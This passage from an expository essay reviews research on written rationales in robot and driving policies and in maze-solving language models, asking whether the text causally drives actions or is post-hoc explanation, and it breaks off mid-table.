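| Task | Put the red pepper in the yellow basket |
| Plan | Go to the pepper, grasp it, go to the basket, release the pepper |
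| Subtask, with a reason | Go to the basket, because the arm has now grasped the pepper |
| Movement, with a reason | Move up, to lift the pepper |
| Gripper position | Coordinates in the camera image |
| Objects | "a red pepper", with the coordinates of a box around it |

Zawalski and colleagues include the task, plan and subtask in the rationale so that the policy will "think carefully", and the movement, gripper position and objects so that it will "look carefully". They argue that a plan alone is not enough, because a robot must also connect its words to what it sees and to where its arm is.

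### Who wrote the labels

Labelling starts with a vision-language model, which describes the scene in the image. An object detector then uses this description and the instruction to draw boxes around the objects.

The movement descriptions come from the robot's log. A program compares the gripper's position at each step with its position a few steps later, ignores changes below a threshold, and turns the rest into stock phrases such as "move left". To find the gripper in the image, the pipeline runs a detector on the pictures and matches the results to the three-dimensional positions in the log. This gives an estimate of how the camera projects the scene, which the program uses to calculate the gripper's place in the image at every step.

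Gemini 1.0, a language model from Google, writes the reasons only after that. Zawalski and colleagues give it the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements. Gemini writes a plan that fits them, assigns each step to a part of the plan, and briefly explains each subtask and movement.

The finished text mixes measurements with guesses. The movement and gripper lines describe what the demonstrator's arm did, with some estimation error. Anyone can check the bounding boxes against the image. But nobody asked the demonstrators what they were trying to do, so there is no record to check the explanations against.

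The policy also copies the pipeline's mistakes. In the traces that Ganai and colleagues print, the list of visible objects includes "the robot task", with coordinates for a box around it. This is probably a stray phrase from the text the pipeline gave the object detector.

### Reasons composed after the action

Like the models that label computer-use recordings, Gemini supplies a purpose for every step, whether or not the person had one. This style of labelling continues in *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which uses a similar prompt to have a model describe the movements the robot most likely made and write "a justification for why it should be executed" for each. Even a good justification may have nothing to do with what caused the movement.

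Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, set out the logic for a related case, driving instructions that annotators write after watching a drive. Call the situation S, the driver's action A and the later label L′. Then

P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S)

where "do" means that someone sets the label to ℓ′ by hand. Rewriting the label can't change a drive that is already over. But the label still helps predict the action, because the annotator saw the action before writing:

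P(A | L′ = ℓ′, S) ≠ P(A | S) in general

The same reasoning applies to Gemini's explanations. But Martinez-Sanchez and Greer point out that the equations describe the demonstrator, not the model that learns from the labels. The trained policy can still come to rely on its text, which then influences the arm in a way it never influenced the demonstrator.

The movement line probably has the strongest effect in this direction, because the program derived it from the same motion that the policy must reproduce. The gripper line may have a similar effect. In the printed traces it holds ten numbers, which look like five successive positions along a path.

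Another problem is that the policy must write its text before it has chosen an action, although it learned from explanations written with the action already known. One explanation in the traces begins "Moving right down allows the robotic arm to move away". The direction comes before both the reason and the line that formally states the movement, so the network has already committed to a direction when it writes the reason. Although the full text comes before the action, this part looks more like an explanation of a decision already made.

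Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the same mismatch in language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. One model sees a question with its answer and writes reasoning to connect them. A student model learns from this reasoning but must later work without the answer. They measure how much more certain the first model becomes about each next word when it can see the answer. Telling it not to reveal the answer reduced the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer, but made the reasoning depend more on the answer by this measure. Asking Gemini to pretend it doesn't know the arm's next movement would therefore probably not solve the problem.

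Driving researchers have tried to fix part of this problem. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model, shows examples of faulty labels from earlier datasets. In one, a car goes straight despite a navigation command to turn left. The label gives road works ahead as the reason and adds that the command "might be for a later point". The paper also warns that labellers who watch a whole video may cite causes that appear only after the driver's decision. Its own procedure marks the moment of decision in each clip and accepts causes only from earlier frames.

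Gemini received the movements for the whole episode, so it could use later ones to explain earlier ones. Cutting each recording at the moment of decision would prevent this. But Gemini would still be given the demonstrator's next action, and its rationale might cite something the demonstrator could see that didn't cause that action.

A more direct remedy is to record reasons while the demonstrator acts. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R³*, tested this in a simulated world where an arm pushes blocks into patterns, with the newer Gemini 3 Flash as the demonstrator. One model learned from the reasoning Gemini wrote as it chose each command, and another from reasoning Gemini added to the demonstrations afterwards. The first model had an average success rate of 35.4% over 14 kinds of task, and the second 34.1%.

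Wu and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because Gemini was explaining its own choices, which should be easier than explaining a person's. They also assume that the live reasoning is faithful, meaning that it captures the true causes of Gemini's choices. The success rates can't test this assumption because they measure only how useful each kind of text is.

### Success on a real arm

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials of each policy on a real arm, across 14 tasks that test new objects, instructions and spatial relations. They used both the familiar camera position and a new one.

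| Camera view | Base model without rationales | Embodied chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | 66% |
| New | 30% | 64% |

The average gap is 28 percentage points, the same gain the paper reports in its abstract. With this many trials, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Moving the camera lowered the base model's performance by 14 points and the rationale-writing policy's by only two.

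Both policies learned from the same robot recordings, so the improvement must come from the added text. But that text adds a lot of information: an object detector's output, the gripper's calculated position, and background information about kitchens from Gemini. The comparison shows that training the policy to generate this text helps, but it doesn't show that the reasons in particular help.

A policy that wrote only plans and subtasks did worse than the full version. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a newer model on a simulated benchmark. Without any text, the policy succeeded 19.0% of the time. Adding the goal, plan, subtask or reasoning alone lowered this by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Adding the movement alone raised it by 4.1 points, movement and reasoning together raised it by 5.2, and all the fields together raised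 it by 8.2.

The lines that help most are therefore descriptions of what the arm is about to do. Explanations seem to help only when they come with such a description, and even then not by much. Ganai and colleagues reached a compatible result by having a policy filter its own training text for whatever best predicted the demonstrator's action. In a simulated benchmark, the filter kept the short movement labels and dropped many of the explanations attached to them. (The mix it chose for the real arm was different, so this may not hold everywhere.)

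A line like "move left" works well for predicting what the arm will do in the next second, but it is much less useful for understanding why.

### A hammer called a screwdriver

The first evidence that people can understand the arm comes from examples. In one failed trial, a hammer was labeled a screwdriver in the policy's text. A reader would naturally conclude that the arm failed because it had misidentified the tool. With the base model, a person watching would see only an arm going to the wrong place.

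The conclusion may well be right, but the example doesn't establish it. The same misreading of the image could have produced the wrong word and the wrong movement separately. Or the policy might have written "screwdriver" by default and failed for an unrelated reason, such as a poor grip. To find out, a researcher would have to correct the word in that trial and see whether the arm moved differently.

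A policy can also misname an object without failing at the task. In a trace that Ganai and colleagues present as an example of effective reasoning, the policy labels the yellow basket "a yellow dish drainer" and then describes releasing the pepper into the basket. Someone debugging the arm would need to know how often such errors appear in successful trials before blaming them for the failed ones. Zawalski and colleagues offer their examples as qualitative insights and give no such count.

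They also concede that the policy could deviate from the plan it has written, which the bypass makes possible.

### One remark per episode

The correction test provides much better evidence. An operator could step in once per episode with a remark in ordinary language. ChatGPT worked the remark into the policy's rationale, and the policy then chose its actions with the corrected text held fixed. This raised the success rate on a set of difficult tasks from 32% to 80%.

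As in Hu and Clune's intervention, the gain suggests that the text can steer the arm's actions. Holding the text fixed may have helped a little by itself, because it stops the policy from changing its plan halfway, but this seems unlikely to explain a gain this large. A control run with the *uncorrected* text held fixed would measure that effect.

It is less clear which part of the text steers the arm. ChatGPT may rewrite the plan, the subtask and the movement together after a single remark. If "move left" becomes "move right", the arm may respond only to those two words and not to the explanation beside them. All the corrections were also meant to help, as in Hu and Clune's test. Later experiments with controlled edits, including *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, test both helpful and harmful changes.

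The test also does not show that the arm's uncorrected text is faithful. Suppose the arm heads for the hammer because of where the hammer is on the table, and writes "screwdriver" because the instruction mentions one. An operator might still redirect the arm by pointing out where the real screwdriver is, even though the original text gave a false account of the mistake.

Foutter and colleagues call a policy *mechanistically* faithful only if the scene affects the action through the text. In the correction test, a person and ChatGPT take over the step from scene to text, so the experiment measures only the step from text to action.

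#### Was the comparison fair?

Zawalski and colleagues also let people modify instructions to help two policies that don't write rationales, OpenVLA and the larger RT-2-X. The rationale-writing policy with corrections did better than both, whether or not people had modified their instructions.

This is a reasonable practical comparison, because the instruction is the only text the other policies accept and so the only place a user could correct them. But OpenVLA and RT-2-X learned from short instructions that name a whole task, so a hint about where to move is unfamiliar input for them. Every step of the embodied chain-of-thought policy's training included plans, subtasks and movements, and ChatGPT put the operator's remark into that familiar format.

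The advantage may therefore come from training on detailed language rather than from writing rationales. A better comparison would use a policy that has learned to follow detailed commands but writes nothing itself, like the one controlling the arm in Wu and colleagues' experiments. That arm follows commands such as "move the red block left", which a separate model or a person can supply.

A written rationale could show the operator the arm's error before they say how to correct it. An operator who reads "screwdriver" next to a box around the hammer knows what to correct. But the operator may often see the problem just by watching the arm. To measure how much the rationale helps, a study would need one group of operators to correct the arm without seeing the text.

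### Rationale-writing robots in 2026

Newer policies outperform the original method. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports real-robot tests in which the original method completed 24% of tasks, compared with 53% for π0.5, a strong general-purpose policy, and 55% for ERVLA, the paper's own policy. The original method completed 60% of tasks in tidy scenes with plainly named objects, but only 6% of long, multi-step tasks.

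On a simulated benchmark that varies the camera, lighting and layout, embodied chain-of-thought scored 24.3% against ERVLA's 86.9%. It scored 0.3% when the camera changed, so the robustness to a new view that Zawalski and colleagues found on their arm did not carry over to this benchmark. The newer policies also have better base models and ways of producing movements, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the rationales.

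Speed is a persistent problem. Ganai and colleagues found that writing every field took more than five seconds per step on the same kind of arm, and that the delays often made the arm drop what it was holding. Its success rate also fell by 31% in scenes with distracting objects. Filtering the text shortened each step to about three seconds and avoided most of that loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualThink-VLA*, argue that text is a poor fit for controlling robots in real time and replace it with compact visual evidence that takes less than a second.

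Researchers are still producing rationales for training, and on a far larger scale. ERVLA learned from 978,743 recorded episodes with text attached, but it writes no text when it acts. *VLA-Δ* (2026) describes other policies that have moved away from writing out their reasoning, including ThinkAct, which compresses its plans into numbers, and ZR-0, which can skip its reasoning when deployed. Written reasoning at run time does help in Wu and colleagues' system, where a model reasons in text to choose commands for a separate policy that moves the arm. When a policy skips its rationale, an operator has no text to read or correct, even if rationales helped in training.

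## Removing the rationale, or moving it after the action

Zawalski and colleagues' robot policy succeeded more often than the same model without rationales, but it had both learned from extra text and written text before each action. If the learning explains the improvement, designers can drop the writing and get a faster robot. If the writing explains it, the words are affecting the action, which is necessary but not sufficient for a rationale to be faithful.

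In some later experiments, a policy trained on rationales acts without them, and in others it writes the rationale after acting. Much of the improvement in performance usually remains, and sometimes nearly all of it does.

### Three explanations for the improvement

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested three explanations. Learning to write about objects, plans and gripper positions might improve the network's *representations*, the internal patterns it uses to encode a scene. The text might make learning easier by splitting up the task, since a network can quickly learn that "move left" goes with a leftward movement and later learn how the image determines the direction. Or the text might just give the network more computation, because each word adds a round of processing.

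To tell these apart, they trained several policies that see rationales, or something like them, during training but write none while acting:

- *Pre-training* teaches the policy to write rationales first, and then to act. *Co-training* teaches both at once from separate examples, so the action never has a rationale to read. Both test the idea about representations.
- *Reasoning dropout* puts the rationale before the action as usual, but removes a random number of its parts from each training example, sometimes all of them. The policy learns to act with or without text, so it can run either way.
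- *Scaffolding* is the same as dropout, except that the policy only reads the rationales and never learns to write them. This tests the idea about easier learning.
- *Empty tokens* replace the rationale with a row of full stops, which adds computation but no information.

The policies had a billion parameters and were trained on LIBERO-90, a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Chen and colleagues tested each policy on the original tasks, on a version where objects start in less familiar places, and on a version that also adds distracting objects. Each policy made 4,500 attempts per version.

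| Policy | Original tasks | Average of three versions | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales at all | 82.0% | 67.4% | |
| Rationales in training and while acting | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Dropout, no text while acting | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Pre-training on rationales | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
| Empty tokens | 79–80% | 63–64% | −3.8 |

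The dropout policy keeps almost all of the improvement without writing a rationale. With distracting objects in the scene, it does slightly better than the policy that writes one (69.1% against 68.2%).

Dropout scores six points higher than scaffolding, and the two differ only in that dropout trains the policy to write the rationales. Dropout also scores seven points higher than co-training, which teaches writing too but doesn't condition the action on the text during training. So the policy benefits most when it learns to write rationales and also practises acting with them in view, even if it sees none after training.

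Chen and colleagues suspect that co-training does badly because the network learns to write and to act with largely separate parameters, but they leave studying the network's internals to others. Pre-training took 100,000 extra training steps, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage, since some policies did about equally well with half the usual number of steps.

The empty-token test is only partial evidence against the third explanation. A written word can store an intermediate result for later steps to use, but a full stop can't, because it is the same whatever the network has computed so far. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their test makes it unlikely that length alone helps a model of this size, but the model could still benefit from working something out in stages.

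The text may still affect the action when the dropout policy writes it. In the earlier example of the cup, Policy A could only guess without its text. The dropout policy can also choose from the image, so it may follow the text when there is some and the image otherwise. The two equal scores show only that the policy can do as well without the text, so they can't rule this out.

### Where writing still helps

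The result changes on a real arm with more varied tasks. Chen and colleagues ran 444 trials with policies trained on Bridge V2, the recordings that Zawalski and colleagues used. The plain policy succeeded 50.5% of the time, and a policy pre-trained on rationales succeeded 69.4% of the time without writing any. Zawalski and colleagues' own policy reached 77.5% with its text on and 60.4% with its text off. (It can run without text because many steps in its training data had no labels.)

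This policy scores 17 points lower with the text switched off, although its parameters stay the same. With about 111 trials in each condition, that gap is unlikely to be chance, so writing does help here. But the pre-trained policy gains 19 of the 27 points that separate the plain policy from the best one, and chance could explain the remaining eight.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks are too narrow for writing out a rationale to matter. Plans and object names hardly vary within a task, so the network can memorise what the rationale would contain. The Bridge recordings, by contrast, cover thousands of tasks, and the evaluation included objects the arm had never handled.

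Without text, the arm tended to grab the wrong object or bump into things. When it had to put food on a raised plate or pot, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 25.0%. When it had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, the rate fell from 66.7% to 22.2%. But when it had to put a mushroom or a carrot to the left or right of the other, the rate rose from 75% to 100%. Each figure comes from few trials, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

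The Bridge result is more encouraging for interpretability, because writing the rationale changes what the arm does. It is less clear how much a reader can trust what the rationale says. In Chen and colleagues' printed examples, some rationales name the wrong objects or ones that don't exist, and the arm still completes the task.

They also present the on-off switch as a convenience, because users can turn the text on when they want it. This could mislead someone investigating an accident. If the robot dropped a glass with its text off, rerunning it with the text on would give an account of a different mode of acting, and the 17-point gap shows that the two modes can behave quite differently.

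Speed is a strong practical reason to leave the text off. With text, the policy took about one action per second on a powerful data-centre chip. Without it, policies of the same design took three or four per second on a consumer graphics card.

### Rationales for training only

ERVLA, the policy introduced in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, builds on the dropout idea. It combines a four-billion-parameter image-and-text model with a second network that generates continuous movements directly from the first model's internal state, without needing any generated text. During training, about half the examples include a rationale, and a switch in the input indicates whether the model should write one. The switch is off during benchmark tests, so the model writes no rationale.

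Training on rationales improves ERVLA's scores substantially. ERVLA scores 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, while a version trained without them scores 70.8%. On VLABench, a harder benchmark with more demanding instructions, ERVLA scores 53.2% and the version trained without rationales scores 40.9%.

ERVLA's performance also depends on its image-and-text model learning to propose five candidate movements and estimate how good each one is. A version without this part still learns from rationales but scores only 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus. The paper does not compare ERVLA with its text on and off, so its results show that training on rationales helps, but not whether writing them out would add anything.

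The study does offer a reason to avoid written rationales. The researchers pre-trained a simpler think-then-act policy on more and more recordings with rationales attached. With four sets of recordings, its scores on VLABench were between 2.2 and 3.6 points lower than with no pre-training. They attribute this to errors in the automatic labels, which carry over from the text to the action that follows. For example, an object detector may draw quite different boxes around the same cup in two nearly identical frames.

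Pre-training on object boxes alone lowered the policy's performance by 6.1 points, and pre-training on gripper positions alone lowered it by 5.6. Reasoning dropout reduced these losses to about one point each. These results complicate the case for interpretability, because boxes and positions are the parts of the rationale that a person can most easily check against the image.

ERVLA also outperformed π0.5 on a real robot when the instructions were indirect, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit". It succeeded on 42% of these tasks, against 31% for π0.5, though the test was small. An operator might most want to read the robot's interpretation in cases like these. If ERVLA picks up a plastic apple, the operator can't tell whether it misunderstood the instruction or mistook the apple for a toy.

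Other policies keep an intermediate step while they act, but replace the words with lists of numbers that people can't read. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that text is too coarse for control, since a phrase like "first complete subtask 1" covers many separate movements and gives little information about the next one. Their policy produces up to two "continuous thoughts", compresses them into vectors of 128 numbers, and uses these to generate movements. They call the thoughts verifiable, but only in the sense that a second copy of the network, with slowly updated parameters, can use them to predict the right movements. The policy averages 64.0% on a benchmark with altered scenes and instructions, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. To inspect the thoughts, the researchers plot them as curves. When someone throws a pair of socks from the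 left of the robot to the right, the curve moves towards the region it occupies when the socks start on the right. An engineer can see from this that the thoughts respond to the change, but would struggle to learn why the policy did anything unexpected.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

A designer who wants both a fast decision and a readable explanation can have the agent act first and explain afterward. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, by researchers at the carmaker Li Auto, compares this order with think-then-act on two driving tasks. In the navigation task, the agent uses signs and arrows in an underground car park to choose a direction. In the path task, it predicts five points to drive through, given a view of an open road and an instruction such as "Park near the silver SUV ahead".

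The researchers first measured whether rationales help by training three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model on the navigation task, each with and without rationales. The weakest version had previously been trained only to connect images with words. The middle one had also been trained on general driving data, and the strongest was then trained on traffic signs and markings as well. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

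| Starting model | No rationales | Rationale before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Images and words only | 63.73% | 68.89% |
| General driving data added | 70.40% | 69.13% |
| Signs and markings added | 73.49% | 72.14% |

Rationales help the weakest model by five points and slightly hurt the other two. On the path task, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths also improves only for the weakest model, falling from 2.23 to 1.95 metres. It rises from 1.75 to 1.87 metres for the middle model and barely changes for the strongest (1.82 to 1.83).

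The paper's explanation is that a weak model needs the text to organise its visual input, while a stronger one already processes that input well enough, so the text only adds a source of error. That is plausible, but the quality of the text also matters. The original rationales mentioned about four irrelevant things each, and 85% contained generic safe-driving advice. When the researchers trained the strongest model on shorter rationales without this clutter, it still wrote its rationale before deciding but scored 73.85%, slightly above the model without rationales. Its path error fell to 1.74 metres, the lowest of any version of that model.

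Moving the original rationales after the decision worked better for navigation than placing them before it. The decide-then-explain model scored 74.50%, compared with 72.14% for think-then-act and 73.49% with no rationales. Explanations written after the decision can't have helped the model choose, so the one-point gain over the model without rationales must come from training on them, as with Chen and colleagues' dropout policy.

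#### Measuring what the decision depends on

To find out what each model relies on, the researchers used two measures. Both ask how much less likely the model becomes to give the correct decision a when they remove one kind of information. The first replaces the image o with a black image o₀:

image contribution = log p(a|o) − log p(a|o₀)

The second leaves the image alone and replaces the rationale r with filler of the same length, r₀:

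text contribution = log p(a|o,r) − log p(a|o,r₀)

The instruction is also part of the input throughout. A contribution of zero means that removing the information makes no difference, and a negative contribution means that the information made the correct decision less likely. Because contributions are logarithms, a text contribution of 1.81 means that the rationale typically makes the correct decision about six times as likely.

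The table gives the results for the strongest model, including a hybrid trained with half its examples in each order. The contributions are for navigation.

| Training | Order when tested | Navigation F1 | Path error | Image contribution | Text contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | | 73.49% | 1.82 m | | |
| Think-then-act | Text first | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide-then-explain | Decision first | 74.50% | 1.80 m | 1.27 | 0.00 |
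| Half of each | Text first | 71.71% | 1.87 m | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Half of each | Decision first | 74.04% | 1.83 m | 1.85 | 0.00 |

A model that produces its action before its rationale has no text to base the action on, so its text contribution is zero by design. The zeros in the last column therefore aren't really findings, and the paper's introduction suggests marking such cases as not applicable.

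The image contributions also need careful interpretation. A rationale that mentions a right-turn exit sign already contains the most useful fact in the image. If that text stays when the image goes black, the model loses little, even though the fact behind its decision came from the image. A completely black image is also unlike anything the model normally sees. The researchers describe this measure as an association rather than a strictly causal effect.

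When the hybrid writes first, it scores almost the same in the table as the ordinary think-then-act model (71.71% against 72.14%), but its text contribution is much smaller. Its rationale makes the correct decision only about 1.4 times as likely, compared with six times for the ordinary model. Comparing the models' scores and reading their text would give no reason to suspect that the ordinary model depends on its rationale far more than the hybrid does.

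The likely cause is the training. The think-then-act model always had the correct rationale in front of it when it learned to decide, so relying on the text was never a mistake. The hybrid had to make half its decisions from the image alone, so it also learned to decide without a rationale. Reasoning dropout also trains a policy to act without text, so it may weaken the link between text and action in the same way, although Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

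#### A wrong rationale in the right place

The researchers also replaced every navigation rationale in the strongest think-then-act model with the same text, which describes a right-turn exit sign and ends with the decision to turn right. The image, instruction and parameters stayed the same. The navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

The path test also used one fixed rationale for every scene, about steering towards a silver SUV. The average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, which is consistent with the low text contribution for paths (0.09).

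The same kind of model therefore depends heavily on its text when it makes a navigation decision and hardly at all when it predicts a path. The examples in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* suggest why. A typical navigation rationale ends by stating the decision, and the model's answer then repeats it. A path rationale might say that the car will slow down and steer towards the right, but it doesn't contain the coordinates of the path's five points, so the model has to get those from the image.

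Navigation rationales therefore control the decision partly because they contain it. The researchers tried to rule out copying with a second test. They kept the model's description of each scene and reversed only the direction words, for instance from "turn left" to "turn right". The score fell to 16.80%. They conclude that the model follows the reasoning rather than matching words. But a model that merely copied the last direction in its text would fail in the same way, because the test changed those words.

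A more informative test would leave the final decision out of the rationale and change the evidence, such as the direction on the exit sign. If the model then turned the other way, its decision would depend on the stated reason, not just the stated conclusion. This difference matters to someone who wants to know why the car turned right.

### How firm is the case for deciding first?

The researchers acknowledge that their main comparison can't isolate the effect of the order used in testing, because the think-then-act and decide-then-explain models were also trained differently. The paper's abstract mentions a model trained with the text first but tested with the decision first, which would help, but the results tables don't include one.

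The hybrid is the closest substitute. With the same parameters, it scores 74.04% when the decision comes first and 71.71% when the rationale does. This is better evidence that writing the rationale first hurts performance somewhat, at least with the original, cluttered rationales.

Most of the other differences are small. The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.1 points for their F1 scores, but the navigation test has only about 5,000 scenes. By a rough calculation, a different set of 5,000 could easily shift a score by half a point or more. Comparisons between models are more reliable than this because every model was tested on the same scenes, but a one-point lead over the model without rationales is still modest, as is the two-centimetre lead on paths.

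The claim that stronger models gain less from rationales is also hard to check. The researchers point out that it depends on Li Auto's private driving data and on a series of matched models that public benchmarks don't provide. The three models differ in their training data as well as their capability. The strongest had specialised training in the signs and markings that matter most in a car park, and its rationales may have added less for that reason alone.

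In a test on public data, acting before writing again worked slightly better, but writing first clearly didn't make the policy worse than having no rationales. The researchers trained OpenVLA on the demonstrations and rationales that Chen and colleagues had prepared for LIBERO-90. It succeeded on 67.1% of attempts when it wrote the rationale first and 69.2% when it acted first, against 62.0% without rationales, a figure the paper credits to earlier work. The two-point gap between the orders could be chance, since each was tested on about 900 attempts. The researchers also left out attempts in which the robot never moved, which would otherwise have counted as failures.

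All of these tasks are short, which *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* lists among its limitations. Task length could matter a lot for whether the rationale should come before or after the action. A robot tidying a whole kitchen might benefit from notes on what it has finished and what comes next, but it can't use them if it writes only after each decision and then discards the text.

### What an explanation after the action can tell a reader

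Decide-then-explain is attractive for a carmaker because the model can respond faster. A navigation decision takes three tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time), and a rationale takes about 130. A model that decides first can stop there, responding about 44 times sooner than one that explains first, or continue with the rationale when someone wants it.

An explanation written after the car decides can't have caused the decision. Editing it won't change the decision either, so an operator can't correct the car the way people corrected Zawalski and colleagues' robot arm. A monitor like Hu and Clune's could still read the text and block a dangerous plan, but only if the car waited for the text before moving, which would give up the speed gained by acting first.

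An explanation written after the action might still be true. Suppose the car detects an exit sign, turns right because of it, and then writes that it turned right because of the sign. The explanation came too late to affect the turn, but it correctly describes the cause. People often do the same when asked why they did something.

There is some reason to hope for this, because one network does both jobs and can use the same internal representation of the scene for each. The researchers also found that a model without rationales attends to the same signs and objects as a model that writes about them. But they note that high attention to part of an image doesn't prove that the model uses it.

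However, training still rewards the network for words that fit the scene and the action, whether or not they describe why the network chose that action. The explanation might mention the sign because explanations of right turns usually do, and it would read just as well even if the car actually turned because the car park's exits are nearly always on the right.

A researcher could test this by removing the exit sign from the image, as with the fallen tree in the earlier example. They could also replace the model's decision with the opposite one and have the model explain it. If the explanation for a left turn is as fluent as the one for a right turn, and cites the same sign, the model's explanations reveal very little about how it decides.

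## Training on traces that are wrong or hard to read

Chen and colleagues' robots kept much of their improvement with the text switched off, but the rationales in their training data mostly made sense. A harsher test is to train a model on text that is wrong or hard for people to follow and see whether it performs worse. Most of these experiments use language models that solve puzzles or answer questions, and researchers usually call the text a *trace*.

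### Rationales as an extra training task

Using rationales only as training material is an older idea than the robot experiments. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had a language model with 540 billion parameters answer questions and write a rationale for each answer. They then trained a model with 220 million parameters on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the rationale:

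loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the rationale

In Hu and Clune's loss, the action depends on the rationale. Here the answer depends only on the question, so the small model can leave out the rationale once training is over. On ANLI, a benchmark that asks whether one text follows from another, rationales raised its accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6%. A model that learned to write the rationale first and then the answer scored 43.5%, so it gained nothing. (Chen and colleagues found the reverse with robots, where training the two tasks separately helped least.)

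The quality of the rationales seems to matter somewhat. When they came from a weaker model with 20 billion parameters, the gains shrank on all four benchmarks. Later researchers ran a more extreme test: they trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained language models to solve mazes by imitating A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. Each cell n gets a score:

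f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) estimates the steps left to the goal by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the open list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. When it closes the goal, it traces back through the cells that led there to get the route.

The trace is a log of these operations. With a start at (1,3) and a goal at (2,5), it might begin like this:

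`create 1 3 c0 c3`, `close 1 3 c0 c3`, `create 1 4 c1 c2`

The last two numbers in each entry are g and h. A program can replay the log and check every step, which nobody can do with ordinary English reasoning.

The models had about 380 million parameters and no prior language training. Each was trained on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. One model's training data contained only mazes and plans, and another's also included the correct A* trace before each plan. A third model's data had *swapped* traces, where each maze kept its correct plan but came with the trace from a different maze.

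Valmeekam and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. The first three types in the table have no loops, while the other two are more open. Each figure is the percentage of mazes for which the model wrote a legal route to the goal.

| Training mazes | Text before the plan | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
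| Wilson | Correct trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on swapped traces helped about as much as training on correct ones on mazes like those in training, and sometimes far more on unfamiliar mazes. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, while those trained on correct traces usually wrote one when their plan was right. On mazes like those in training, a valid trace accompanied 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct plans and 81.1% of the random-walls model's.

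A swapped trace describes another maze, so it can't reveal the route. The model has to work out the route from the description of its own maze, which it can still read when it writes the plan. Yang and colleagues' maze agent had no such bypass from observation to action, so it would have had to guess the route if its search snapshots had been swapped.

It is unclear why swapped traces help at all. They still follow the rules of the grid, so practice at writing them may teach the network about neighbouring cells and distances. They also give the network more steps to compute, although rows of full stops, which also add steps, did not help Chen and colleagues' robots. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

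On random walls, the model trained on correct traces may do worse because it uses what it writes. About 31% of its responses contained a trace that the checker couldn't parse, compared with 4% for the swapped version. Errors in a trace will tend to mislead a model that relies on it, like Policy A in the cup example, but not a model that ignores it. The results therefore don't necessarily show that meaningful traces are harmful. Giving the model perfect traces during the test, as Hu and Clune did with their agent's thoughts, would be one way to check this explanation.

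The model doesn't always use the trace it writes, though. In about 7% of its responses, the trace followed all the rules of A* but led to a different plan from the one the model then gave.

Further training can also weaken the connection. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training the random-walls model with reinforcement learning. Its success on random walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. (The Wilson model's traces stayed valid about 98% of the time on its own kind of maze.)

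### Where the meaning does matter

Most robot policies and language-model agents start from a pretrained model, so results from small networks trained from scratch on mazes may not apply to them. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. Swapped traces did not help this model, and on four of the five maze types it did slightly or much worse with them than when trained on plans alone. On depth-first mazes, it succeeded 99.3% of the time when trained with correct traces, compared with 78.2% for plans alone and 76.6% for swapped traces.

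Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their others, and point out that training on swapped traces greatly improves on the original, untrained Qwen model. But training on plans alone improves on it just as much, so it is better to compare the models trained with and without traces. In that comparison, traces that match the problem do better.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study of school mathematics partly by the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. The researchers used computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that need up to 23. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

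| Text before the answer | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
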